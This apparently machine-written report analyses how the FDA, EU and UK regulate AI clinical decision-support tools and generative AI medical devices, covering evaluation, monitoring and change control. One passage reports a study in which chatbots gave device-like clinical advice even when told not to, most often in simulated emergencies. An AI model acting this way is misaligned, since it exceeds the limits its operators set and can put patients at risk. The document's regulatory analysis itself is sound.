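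Urgency can also make software a device. The FDA reasons that a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision probably won't have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for such decisions fails Criterion 4. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can qualify for enforcement discretion, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Software can recommend a care pathway for chronic low back pain without being a device, but not for acute pain after an injury that may need immediate treatment. Software that alerts clinicians to sepsis or stroke is a device no matter how clearly it shows the basis for its alerts.

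In 2022, the FDA treated urgency as a reason for software to fail Criterion 3. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides from an FDA webinar, confirms that urgency is now considered under Criterion 4. This makes little practical difference because software has to meet all four criteria. Defining "time-critical" would have been more useful because, as Gonzalez and Newberger observe, it isn't clear how far beyond 24 hours a prediction must extend to avoid FDA review.

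Cooley calls the FDA's reasoning on urgency controversial because doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and the agency cites only one paper, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. That paper is weak support, but recent trials in which doctors followed flawed AI advice are stronger evidence for the concern.

### One tool in three versions

The FDA has no example that follows one product from the laboratory to the clinic, so the following hypothetical example is the author's own application of the criteria. A company builds an agent that searches studies and databases for cancer drugs, then sells three versions of it.

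The research version ranks existing drugs for scientists to test on tumour cells. The FDA's guidance doesn't address research-only tools, but US law defines a device largely by its intended use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so software for choosing laboratory experiments should fall outside the definition. If it does, the four criteria don't apply, because they only exclude software that would otherwise be a device. The tool then doesn't have to meet Criterion 3, which requires users to be health professionals rather than scientists.

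The company could lose this position through its marketing. ChatDRex's developers present their tool as a way for both clinicians and researchers to find possible treatments. A similar claim about the company's research version would describe a clinical use, and a "research only" label would then offer little protection.

The oncology version lists treatment options based on a patient's diagnosis and laboratory results. Individual laboratory results are medical information, so the software can meet Criteria 1 and 2. A list for an oncologist meets Criterion 3. The software can be non-device CDS if the company also shows the studies, their strengths and how they match the patient, as in the FDA's cancer example. If the company shows only the ranking, the software is a device.

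The sequencing version also interprets a variant call format (VCF) file, which lists the places where a tumour's DNA differs from a reference sequence. The FDA treats these files as patterns, even when they have been filtered to include only variants linked to disease. One of its examples, software that reads a VCF file and recommends approved treatments, is almost identical to this version. That software is a device because it fails Criteria 1 and 2, and a longer list of options or a better explanation wouldn't change its status.

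| | Research version | Oncology version | Sequencing version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criterion 1: type of data | Not needed | Met | Failed |
| Criterion 2: medical information | Not needed | Met if it uses accepted sources | Failed |
| Criterion 3: recommendations to a professional | Not needed | Met by a list of options | Met by a list of options |
| Criterion 4: independent review | Not needed | Met if the oncologist can check the basis | Met if the oncologist can check the basis |
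| Likely US status | Not a device | Not a device if it meets all four | Device |

Software can still use some genetic information without counting as a medical device. In another of the FDA's examples, an oncologist enters the result of an FDA-authorised test for mutations in *EGFR*, a gene that can drive lung cancer, and the software lists approved treatments for patients with that result. The same mutation could appear in a VCF file, but software reading that file would have to interpret the variants, whereas the entered result comes from a test already validated for that cancer.

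This distinction makes sense, but it doesn't settle cases that fall between the two examples. A laboratory might send the oncologist a written report naming dozens of variants, some from tests the FDA has not authorised, and the agent could read that report instead of the file. The guidance allows software to use the findings in a radiologist's report without analysing the scan, which suggests that a written genetic report might be acceptable too. However, the FDA also requires that accepted sources support the information's relevance to patient care, and many variants have no established meaning for treatment.

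### Whether a new hypothesis counts as accepted information

Suppose the oncology version also suggests a drug that nobody has tested against the patient's cancer. The agent found one paper linking the cancer to a protein and another showing that the drug blocks that protein. The FDA expects the relevance of information used in non-device CDS to be supported by "well-understood and accepted sources". Both papers might qualify, but it's less clear that the agent's conclusion does.

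A developer could argue that combining published evidence is the purpose of decision-support software. The FDA's examples of such software include matching a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers and ranking cancer drugs by analysing a database of clinical studies. Both functions do more than repeat a textbook, and the second may produce a ranking that no paper contains.

The FDA's description of accepted sources suggests the opposite. It covers what doctors or scientists already widely accept and what has scientific evidence behind it. A hypothesis the agent has just produced can't be widely accepted. Data accepted only for some other purpose isn't enough either. The FDA's example of software that predicts deaths after a lung transplant would lose its enforcement discretion if it used data sources that were not well understood and accepted "for the stated clinical use". The papers on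 the protein may be accepted as biology but not as a reason to treat a patient.

The agent's hypothesis therefore probably doesn't count under Criterion 2. In a related FDA example, software recommends a diagnosis using information that can't be traced to accepted sources, and Faruq and Deoras list this as a failure of Criterion 2. If the FDA applied the same reasoning to treatment, a recommendation based on the agent's new inference would be a device function. This is uncertain because, as Covington notes, the FDA doesn't address tools that rely on emerging evidence or new kinds of data.

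Publishing a finding shouldn't by itself change whether software that relies on it counts as a medical device. The FDA includes peer-reviewed literature among accepted sources, but a single paper on cultured cells doesn't make a treatment widely accepted. For example, the proposal to use baricitinib for COVID-19 was still untested when *The Lancet* published it. Once the FDA had approved the drug for certain COVID-19 patients, software could recommend it to their doctors by citing the label.

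The FDA's examples of cancer drug lists involve drugs approved for the patient's cancer. But clinical guidelines also recommend some off-label uses, and the FDA accepts guidelines as a source. A careful developer could include those uses, cite the guideline, and keep untested hypotheses in the research version.

### The case for and against the 2026 revision

The main argument for the revision is that the 2022 guidance created barriers Congress had not intended. Covington reports that critics, including the chairman of the US Senate's health committee, thought some of the guidance's conditions had no basis in the law and discouraged useful products. A company whose software found only one suitable drug had to either add worse options, which would not have helped doctors, or accept regulation as a device.

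Gonzalez and Newberger write that the 2022 version also seemed to require disclosures that were "virtually impossible to meet". The FDA now tells makers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the clinician. This should help doctors as well as companies, since a busy doctor is more likely to read a short explanation than a long technical document.

Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They agree that its oversight of low-risk software was sometimes too cautious, but they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if the software's makers have not validated them properly. The FDA previously treated such scores as failing Criterion 3, but its new examples extend enforcement discretion to several of them. The agency made this change without first asking for public comment, which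 they consider unusual for a revision of this size.

The exception for single recommendations is a modest change on its own, because software could already rank several drugs and a hurried doctor might choose the first. The stronger objection is to the exclusion itself, because none of the four criteria is based on how much harm a wrong recommendation could do. Software that lists chemotherapy drugs can escape the review required for a program that measures a mole in a medical photograph.

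As a safeguard, the US health secretary can bring a software function back under device law, after notice and public comment, by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But evidence of harm may be hard to collect, because makers of non-device software don't have to report injuries under device law. It would help modestly if companies published the validation results that the FDA already recommends they give clinicians. Hospitals could then compare products before buying them, and researchers could check the companies' claims.

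Hospitals that build their own tools pose a further problem because they might not sell them. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. The framework could account for a hospital's ability to test a tool on its own patients, which an outside seller often lacks.

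### General-purpose chatbots in the clinic

A chatbot that a company offers for general tasks such as writing and programming doesn't become a medical device when a doctor uses it to help with a prescription. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that health workers increasingly use such chatbots for clinical decisions, and that the chatbots would probably be devices if their makers marketed them for that purpose.

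A disclaimer doesn't settle whether software is a medical device. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which helps consumers understand test results and can use their uploaded health records. OpenAI says in its marketing that the product isn't a diagnostic tool. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that a maker's claims about intended use aren't enough to escape FDA regulation. The argument is strongest when a product's name, features and advertising all encourage the use that its disclaimer rules out.

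Companies may also find it hard to keep a chatbot within the exclusion. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that two popular models readily gave decision support that would make software a device. According to Penn LDI, they did so even when told not to, most often in simulated emergencies. Those models are now old, and newer ones may follow instructions better. But a chatbot that accepts free text and files can still receive an urgent question, a scan or a VCF file, and its answer to any of these could fall outside the exclusion.

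Some chatbots, such as OpenAI's free ChatGPT for Clinicians, are now explicitly intended for professionals. Its search tool draws on peer-reviewed papers, government agencies and medical societies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. The FDA accepts these kinds of sources, but the chatbot could still misrepresent them, and using them doesn't show that the product meets Criterion 4 for every question a clinician might ask.

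Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria. The agency's guidance mentions AI only as an example of a method that makers might summarise for users. It would therefore be wrong to assume that all of these products are devices, or that none are.

A company can avoid this uncertainty by seeking authorisation. In July 2026, the FDA cleared UpDoc, the first software device with a language model that talks to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. Software that advises patients can't be non-device CDS, so UpDoc couldn't have used the exclusion for that function.

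More specific rules may follow, but none are in force. The FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. When published, that draft will still be only a proposal for comment.

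### European device rules and the AI Act

In the European Union, which has no equivalent of the four US criteria, software is generally a device under the Medical Device Regulation if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or monitor individual patients. Rule 11 of the regulation sets the software's risk class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software, apart from programs that monitor the body, is in class I, the lowest.

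Any device above class I must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether the product meets EU requirements. The research version of the cancer tool would not be a device because it doesn't inform decisions about patients. The oncology version would be at least class IIa, and probably higher, because the wrong cancer drug can cause serious or fatal harm. Showing the oncologist every study would not exempt it. The same product could therefore reach American doctors without regulatory review but need a notified body's approval in Europe. The sequencing version may fall under a separate EU regulation because it interprets laboratory tests.

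Under the AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. Both clinical versions would therefore probably be high-risk, and their maker would also have to meet the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and record-keeping.

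Article 2(6) of the Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The research version could qualify if the company offered it only to scientists. A tool offered to both researchers and clinicians, as ChatDRex is, would not have research as its sole purpose. Article 2(8) also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company could therefore test an agent on old patient records under that exemption, but not in a working clinic.

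*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed the high-risk requirements but left both research exemptions unchanged. It came into force on 27 July 2026. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices must now comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply.

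A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing an LLM agent's underlying model could end the grace period if it counts as a significant design change. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether it does, so a hospital or company should settle the question before accepting such an update.

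Lawmakers delayed the requirements partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated that month). Companies also need notified bodies with the right expertise. The Omnibus gives these organisations separate codes for different technologies and lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies, separately from the code for generative AI. The maker of an LLM agent may therefore have to find out which code covers its product.

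Medical device companies asked to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. Lawmakers made a similar change for machinery but kept medical devices under both laws. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which duties it can limit because another law already provides equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI. According to Taylor Wessing, its effect will depend on the final text, so companies can't yet plan on a single set of rules.

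### UK policy and the AI Airlock

In Great Britain, software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment can be a device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. The 2002 regulations use risk classes from older EU directives, which put much standalone software in the lowest class and let makers certify it themselves. In 2022, the British government announced plans to move some software into higher classes. Under the older classes, the oncology version might reach British doctors without the outside assessment that Rule 11 requires.

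The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), opened the AI Airlock programme in 2024. In the programme, companies work with the regulator and other experts to find out how to test AI products that existing methods don't suit well. The first group of products included AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from medical guidelines. Taking part doesn't authorise a company to sell its product, and companies still have to comply with device law.

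British and American regulators are also discussing their approaches with each other. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, officials from both countries described work on frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Until those frameworks become law or guidance, a company must classify its product separately for each market, and approval in one does not establish its status in another.

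## How a generative AI device could be evaluated before and after release

The maker of a language-model product that counts as a medical device usually has to show the FDA that the product is safe and effective. The agency has not settled what evidence this requires when users can ask anything and the same question can get different answers. It released a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 to collect advice. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA web page that introduces the paper, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes no change in policy and sets no expectations for what companies must submit. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to act on its ideas.

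Generative AI models produce new text, images or other content. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a medical device using such a model can change after release, when someone updates the model, its instructions, the sources it searches or its safety filters. The results of a test before release may therefore no longer apply to the device a year later.

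### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests judging each function of a product by what it does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four categories for what a function does.

| What the function does | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Gives information without directing action | A risk score for a future heart problem |
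| Gives information that directs action | Strongly worded advice to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a health professional's supervision | A drug order that a doctor must approve (author's example) |
| Acts on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat |

The consequences axis runs from limited to severe. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, gives more of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk. Telling someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin, is high-risk, although all three functions only give information. Among unsupervised actions, prescribing an antibiotic for strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

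The FDA would look at what an answer does rather than how the company labels it. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive. A chat can begin with general information and end with an instruction, so the FDA is considering evaluating whole conversations. It is also considering higher ratings for tools used by patients, who may not recognise a mistake, and for measurements that no user can check. A tool that sent everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure, because unnecessary care has downsides too.

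One weakness of the activity axis is that a tool gets credit for being supervised even if the supervision doesn't work. If a doctor approves every order in two seconds, the tool counts as supervised rather than independent but is no safer, and the trials of flawed AI advice suggest that many doctors would miss a bad order. The FDA could address this by testing the doctor and the tool together. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that the agency recognises that the pair may be the right unit to test for some uses.

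Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not specified a level of testing for any region of the two-axis chart, or explained how the chart relates to the agency's existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices.

### Ten benchmark elements

The FDA is considering a competency-based evaluation, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first have to pass benchmarking, a set of laboratory tests similar to an examination, and then perform well in realistic clinical conditions. It would be checked further once in use. Innolitics lists ten elements of the benchmarking tests.

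| Group | Element | What a test would look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Timely warnings, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within its purpose | Resistance to manipulation, without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | No false confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions |
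| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions before settling on an answer |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, units, implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Clear language, no pressure on the user, low automation bias |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Stable answers when the question is repeated or reworded |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Similar quality across ages, dialects, accents and reading levels |
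| Agents only | Conduct of multi-step tasks | Safe plans, recognition of tool errors, human approval before irreversible steps |

A company would choose the elements that fit its product and set the pass marks in advance. It would test the finished product, not just the language model, as the joint FDA and EMA principles also recommend for drugs. The tenth element would catch a fault like ToolUniverse's loss of the ClinVar mark only if the test included tool results that look normal but are incomplete.

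Public benchmarks are also prone to leakage. The FDA asks whether outside organisations could keep test sets secret and run parts of the assessment. Innolitics likes the idea of a common test because reviewers could compare products. But companies would tune their products to it, so a sponsor (the company seeking authorisation) should also have to test its product on cases from the clinics where it plans to sell.

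Setting the pass marks may be harder than writing the tests. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA doesn't discuss how a company should write the design requirements that the marks would come from. A developer can count how many emergencies its product misses in 1,000 conversations, but somebody still has to decide how many misses are tolerable.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

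Benchmarking can't show how a device performs with real users and patients. The FDA lists five ways to find out, which Innolitics arranges by increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. running the device on the records of past patients;
2. shadow deployment on live cases;
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients;
4. having clinicians judge its output on real cases; and
5. a prospective clinical study, which may be a randomised trial.

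Not every device would need the fifth, and the order is approximate. Actors can test whether a chatbot asks about chest pain, but shadow deployment exposes the device to records with missing pages and patients who contradict themselves. Neither method can show whether clinicians would follow the device's advice or patients would benefit.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. A tool that does worse than an oncologist could still help a clinic that has none. But the company would then have to restrict the tool's intended use to such clinics. Otherwise, a hospital with oncologists could buy it based on evidence that doesn't apply there.

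### Independence of human and LLM graders

Most of these tests need someone to judge the answers. The FDA's suggested principles call for graders who are independent of both the sponsor and the developer of the underlying model. The principles would discourage the arrangement in the first Kenyan study of AI Consult, where OpenAI chose the raters for a tool that uses its own model. Innolitics reports that the expectation of independence would also apply "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM".

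It is easy to check that a language model used as a grader comes from a different company than the model it grades, but that isn't enough to make their errors independent. The two companies may train their models on much of the same text, so the grader may accept an outdated dose because it learned the same one. The sponsor therefore needs people to judge a sample of the answers to find out which errors the grader misses.

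Innolitics suggests having people grade about 1,000 of 10,000 reports and a language model grade the rest, with audits that require more than 95% acceptance. Overall agreement is the wrong measure for rare, severe errors. If 20 of the 1,000 reports contain a severe error, a grader that passes every report agrees with the human graders on 98% of them and catches none of the errors. The sponsor should report how many of the 20 the grader caught. A grader that caught all 20 could still miss one severe error in seven on other reports, so the test needs more such cases, including planted ones.

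Human graders aren't a fixed standard either, since AI Consult's reviewers disagreed with each other. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel's consensus or with a typical clinician. Reporting only the consensus would leave out the panel's disagreements, so sponsors should publish those too.

### A treatment list and an insulin tool

One of the two tools compared here reads a tumour's genetic file and lists approved drugs for an oncologist, and the other tells people with type 2 diabetes how to change their dose of long-acting insulin. The FDA has placed advice on adjusting insulin near the risky end of its chart, but the rest of the comparison is the author's own.

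The cancer tool gives information without directing action, as long as it offers a real choice. The consequences could still be severe, because the tool might omit the best drug, and the oncologist can't easily check how the software interpreted the genetic file. The insulin tool directs action by a patient, who may take the dose within minutes. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death. If the tool sent the dose straight to a pump, it would be acting on its own and would fall into the highest-risk category.

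| | Treatment list for oncologists | Insulin instructions for patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most important benchmarks | Reading of variants, omitted drugs, outdated labels, tool errors | Arithmetic, units, implausible readings, signs of low blood sugar, accents |
| Clinical confirmation | Past cases, then shadow deployment, with oncologists judging omissions | Actors, then a prospective study that counts episodes of low blood sugar |
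| Main check after release | Review of sampled lists, especially after new drug approvals | Glucose readings and follow-up of every severe episode |

The cancer tool could probably go on sale without a randomised trial if it only reported established matches between variants and approved drugs, but its maker would need to show that oncologists notice when a reported match is wrong. An insulin tool that used a language model to set the dose would need a study in patients, because written cases cannot establish how often people would be harmed at home. A company can avoid much of that burden by using fixed rules to set the dose, as UpDoc did.

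### UpDoc's fixed dosing rules

The FDA cleared UpDoc, a phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes, on 23 December 2025 (K253281). The company did not announce it until 25 June 2026, according to McGuireWoods.

According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a health professional enters each patient's plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses by typing, tapping or talking. A separate part of the software calculates the next dose from the plan.

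The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, describes several limits. By default, a dose can change by no more than 20% at a time, so a patient on 30 units could go up to 36. Under the plan, a listed symptom may change the dose or lock the system. A symptom that isn't in the plan always locks the system, and the app tells the patient to seek medical attention. The software doesn't interpret or diagnose symptoms.

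UpDoc reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The comparison device was d-Nav, an insulin calculator with the same intended use but no conversational feature. UpDoc's maker submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, but did no clinical testing. The lack of clinical testing is easier to defend for a calculator that applies a doctor's rules than for a model that generates its own rules.

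The conversation can still cause a wrong dose. Suppose a patient says their fasting glucose is 118 mg/dL, which is within a target range of 80 to 130, and the agent records 180. The dosing rules would then be applied correctly to a false reading and might raise a dose that should have stayed the same. The 20% limit reduces the harm from one such mistake but not from a repeated one. The published records don't show how often the agent records spoken readings correctly. Reading each number back to the patient would be a simple safeguard.

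These records mention chat and voice but not the language model that the company advertises. This omission may explain why sources disagree about whether the FDA has cleared any generative AI device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, apparently none of them generative. MedTech Dive likewise reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. UpDoc may contain a language model, but the FDA's decision is not a precedent for letting a language model choose a dose.

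### Epic's sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model, a prediction tool older than today's language models, shows what can go wrong when nobody checks a device in use. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, offered the model to score each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

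Epic had reported that its sepsis model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan the figure was 63%, and guessing would give 50%. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before use. The results also came from a single hospital system, which used its own definition of sepsis.

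The tool may have performed poorly in Michigan from its first day. That would be a failure to transfer to a new hospital rather than drift, which is a change in performance over time. A change closer to drift occurred early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Wong and colleagues found that the daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21% across 24 hospitals. Some of those alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but the Michigan hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because it produced too many alerts. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

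An ordinary check on local patients would have exposed the weak results much sooner. Hospitals had the records to run one, but a hospital that buys a finished product may assume that its maker has already tested it.

### Checks after release

Periodic re-benchmarking is one of three kinds of monitoring the FDA describes. The company repeats its original tests on a schedule and whenever the product changes. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes lengthening the intervals for devices whose results stay stable, which would save hospitals money. But repeating the same cases shows only whether the device has changed, not whether a clinic's patients have become older or a new drug has changed the best treatment, so the test set has to change too.

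In sample-based review, independent clinicians read some of the device's real inputs and answers. They can find mistakes that nobody thought to test for, but rare mistakes can take a long time to find. Suppose a tool gives 10,000 answers a week and makes a severe error in one of every 1,000. If reviewers read 100 random answers a week and recognise every severe error they see, they have about a 10% chance of finding one each week. On average, they would find the first after about ten weeks, by which time the tool would have made about 100 severe errors.

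Detecting a change in the rate of severe errors is even harder. If the rate doubled, the reviewers would have to read about 9,000 answers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the rise from random variation, which would take more than a year and a half at 100 answers a week. Reviewing more of the answers about dangerous drugs, or those that clinicians overrode, would find severe errors sooner, but the reviewers would still need a random sample to estimate the overall rate.

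Drift detection relies on automatic measurements that can raise an alarm within days. A clinic might track its patients' ages, the share of records without a kidney test and the share of answers that contain a warning. A sudden shift shows that something has changed but not whether the advice got worse, as the COVID-19 sepsis alerts illustrate. Patients' outcomes would show whether it did, but they take longer to collect. The FDA also asks whether other AI agents could do some of the monitoring and how to evaluate those agents.

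Incident reports are the fourth source of information and the only one already compulsory for some organisations. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause them if repeated. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but reporting is voluntary for doctors' offices and patients. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Reporting rules have tightened since then, but a person still has to notice that the device contributed to an incident. Omissions are especially likely to go unreported because few patients learn that an agent left the right drug off a list.

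### When the product or its model changes

In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes certain changes in advance and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. UpDoc's plan allows new default values, insulin products, dosing features, screen designs and ways of entering data. Every change must keep the dosing rules deterministic and pass all the automated tests. The company must also tell users what has changed.

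Replacing the language model isn't on UpDoc's list, so the company would have to decide under the ordinary rules whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the FDA would have to review it first. The list does include adding languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, as an interface improvement. That seems reasonable for on-screen instructions. If it also covered spoken readings, it could introduce a new source of wrong numbers, so the company should test speech in each language.

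Plans of this kind suit changes that a company can foresee, which may not include a model supplier's updates. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options under consideration, which range from documenting a change in the company's own quality records to getting the FDA's permission first. It would make sense to choose among them based on how the change could affect patients. A new model that chooses doses should need more review than one that rewords reminders, even if the company installs both by editing the same line of code.

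The company first has to know that the model has changed. It can require notice in its contract and pay for a fixed version, but suppliers eventually retire old versions. In 2024 Innolitics proposed running a set of test questions every night to detect unannounced updates. A set of 200 questions would clearly show a drop from 95% to 85% correct, but not a rise in severe errors from one in 1,000 to five in 1,000, because even the higher rate would produce only one severe error per run on average.

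The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which the developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model that other companies build on) would give the agency confidential information. Hall Render lists possible contents, including where the training data came from, known failures, results for different patient groups and commitments about updates. A device company could refer to the file with the developer's permission. This would help companies that rent a model meet the FDA's requests for details of its training data.

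A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to prove that its own product was safe. Hospitals would not see the file, so it would not help them with their own checks. Model developers also have little reason to take part, as the FDA recognises, unless their customers start to demand it.

### More uncertainty in return for monitoring

The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would benefit from lower costs before release, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release covers one version of the product in one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring continues as the product changes, and can reveal failures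 that nobody predicted. The argument has merit, since even the Kenyan trial, with more than 9,000 patients, was too small to show whether AI Consult changed the rate of deaths and hospital admissions.

Some harms will therefore appear only in wide use, whatever the FDA requires. That is a reason to monitor every device, but not by itself a reason to release one with less evidence. Doing so would save the company money but put patients at greater risk, often without their knowledge. Monitoring protects later patients from a fault only after earlier patients have been exposed to it. In the earlier example, the weekly review would find its first severe error after about 100 had occurred.

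The exchange also requires a regulator that can enforce the monitoring requirements. Lenz writes that the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority, and that the FDA's device centre has in practice been reluctant to accept evidence gathered after release in place of evidence gathered before it. If a company could miss its monitoring targets and keep selling, patients would have taken the risk without the protection that monitoring was meant to provide.

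The proposal is easier to accept for tools whose mistakes are mild, quickly noticed and frequent enough to measure. A tool that explains test results to nurses might qualify. An insulin tool whose language model chose the dose would not, because its worst errors could be rare and fatal. For products in between, the FDA could allow release in a few clinics and permit wider sales only after reviewers had checked a set number of cases. To show that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, for instance, reviewers would need about 3,000 independent cases without a severe error. Patients in those clinics should know that the evidence is incomplete.

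### Responses to the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. In a letter of that date, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and use them to set expectations for evidence. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. The Chamber represents model developers, device makers and health systems. These groups have different interests in who should pay for monitoring.

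Provider groups want companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument is convincing for faults in the model or its software, which a clinic can't inspect. But the Epic case shows that some failures are visible only in a hospital's own records, so hospitals would at least have to share data and report problems.

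The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. Its priorities, according to the FDA's summary of a 2024 advisory meeting, were transparency, validation, fit with clinical work, and privacy and security. A speaker at the same meeting wanted the FDA to remove unsafe consumer products from the market promptly. The FDA would need the power to do this if it accepted less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward.

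Two other groups stated their positions before the discussion paper appeared. The National Health Council, a coalition of patient organisations, asked the FDA to make companies disclose, in language patients can understand, what AI does in a device. The technology trade group CTA wanted the FDA to try its existing rules first and adapt them where necessary, because rules written for unchanging products could delay safety updates. Both requests are compatible with the FDA's ideas, and disclosure would cost companies little.

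The FDA appears to have issued no draft or final guidance on generative AI devices between the end of the comment period and early December 2026. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the comments would inform future guidance. Covington notes that the main guidance took years to follow the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, but the agency authorised the first change control plans as early as 2020. Companies may again have to look to the FDA's decisions on individual products to learn what it will accept.

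## What journals require of studies and software

A company that sells software for treatment advice may need a regulator's permission, but a laboratory that publishes an agent for choosing experiments usually doesn't. A journal's editors and reviewers may therefore be the only outsiders who examine the agent before other people use it. Journals can ask authors for a full report of the study, access to the software and data, and a statement of how they used AI to do the work or write the paper. Authors can meet one requirement and fail another, for instance by describing an agent in detail without providing a way to run it.

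### Which guideline fits which study

A reporting guideline is a checklist of the information a paper should contain. Many journals now require authors to follow one, according to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*. The right guideline depends on the type of study.

| Type of study | Guideline | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development or testing of a language model for a healthcare task | TRIPOD-LLM | TxAgent's test on questions from drug labels |
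| Evaluation of a chatbot that summarises clinical evidence or gives health advice | CHART | A comparison of chatbots' answers to patients' questions |
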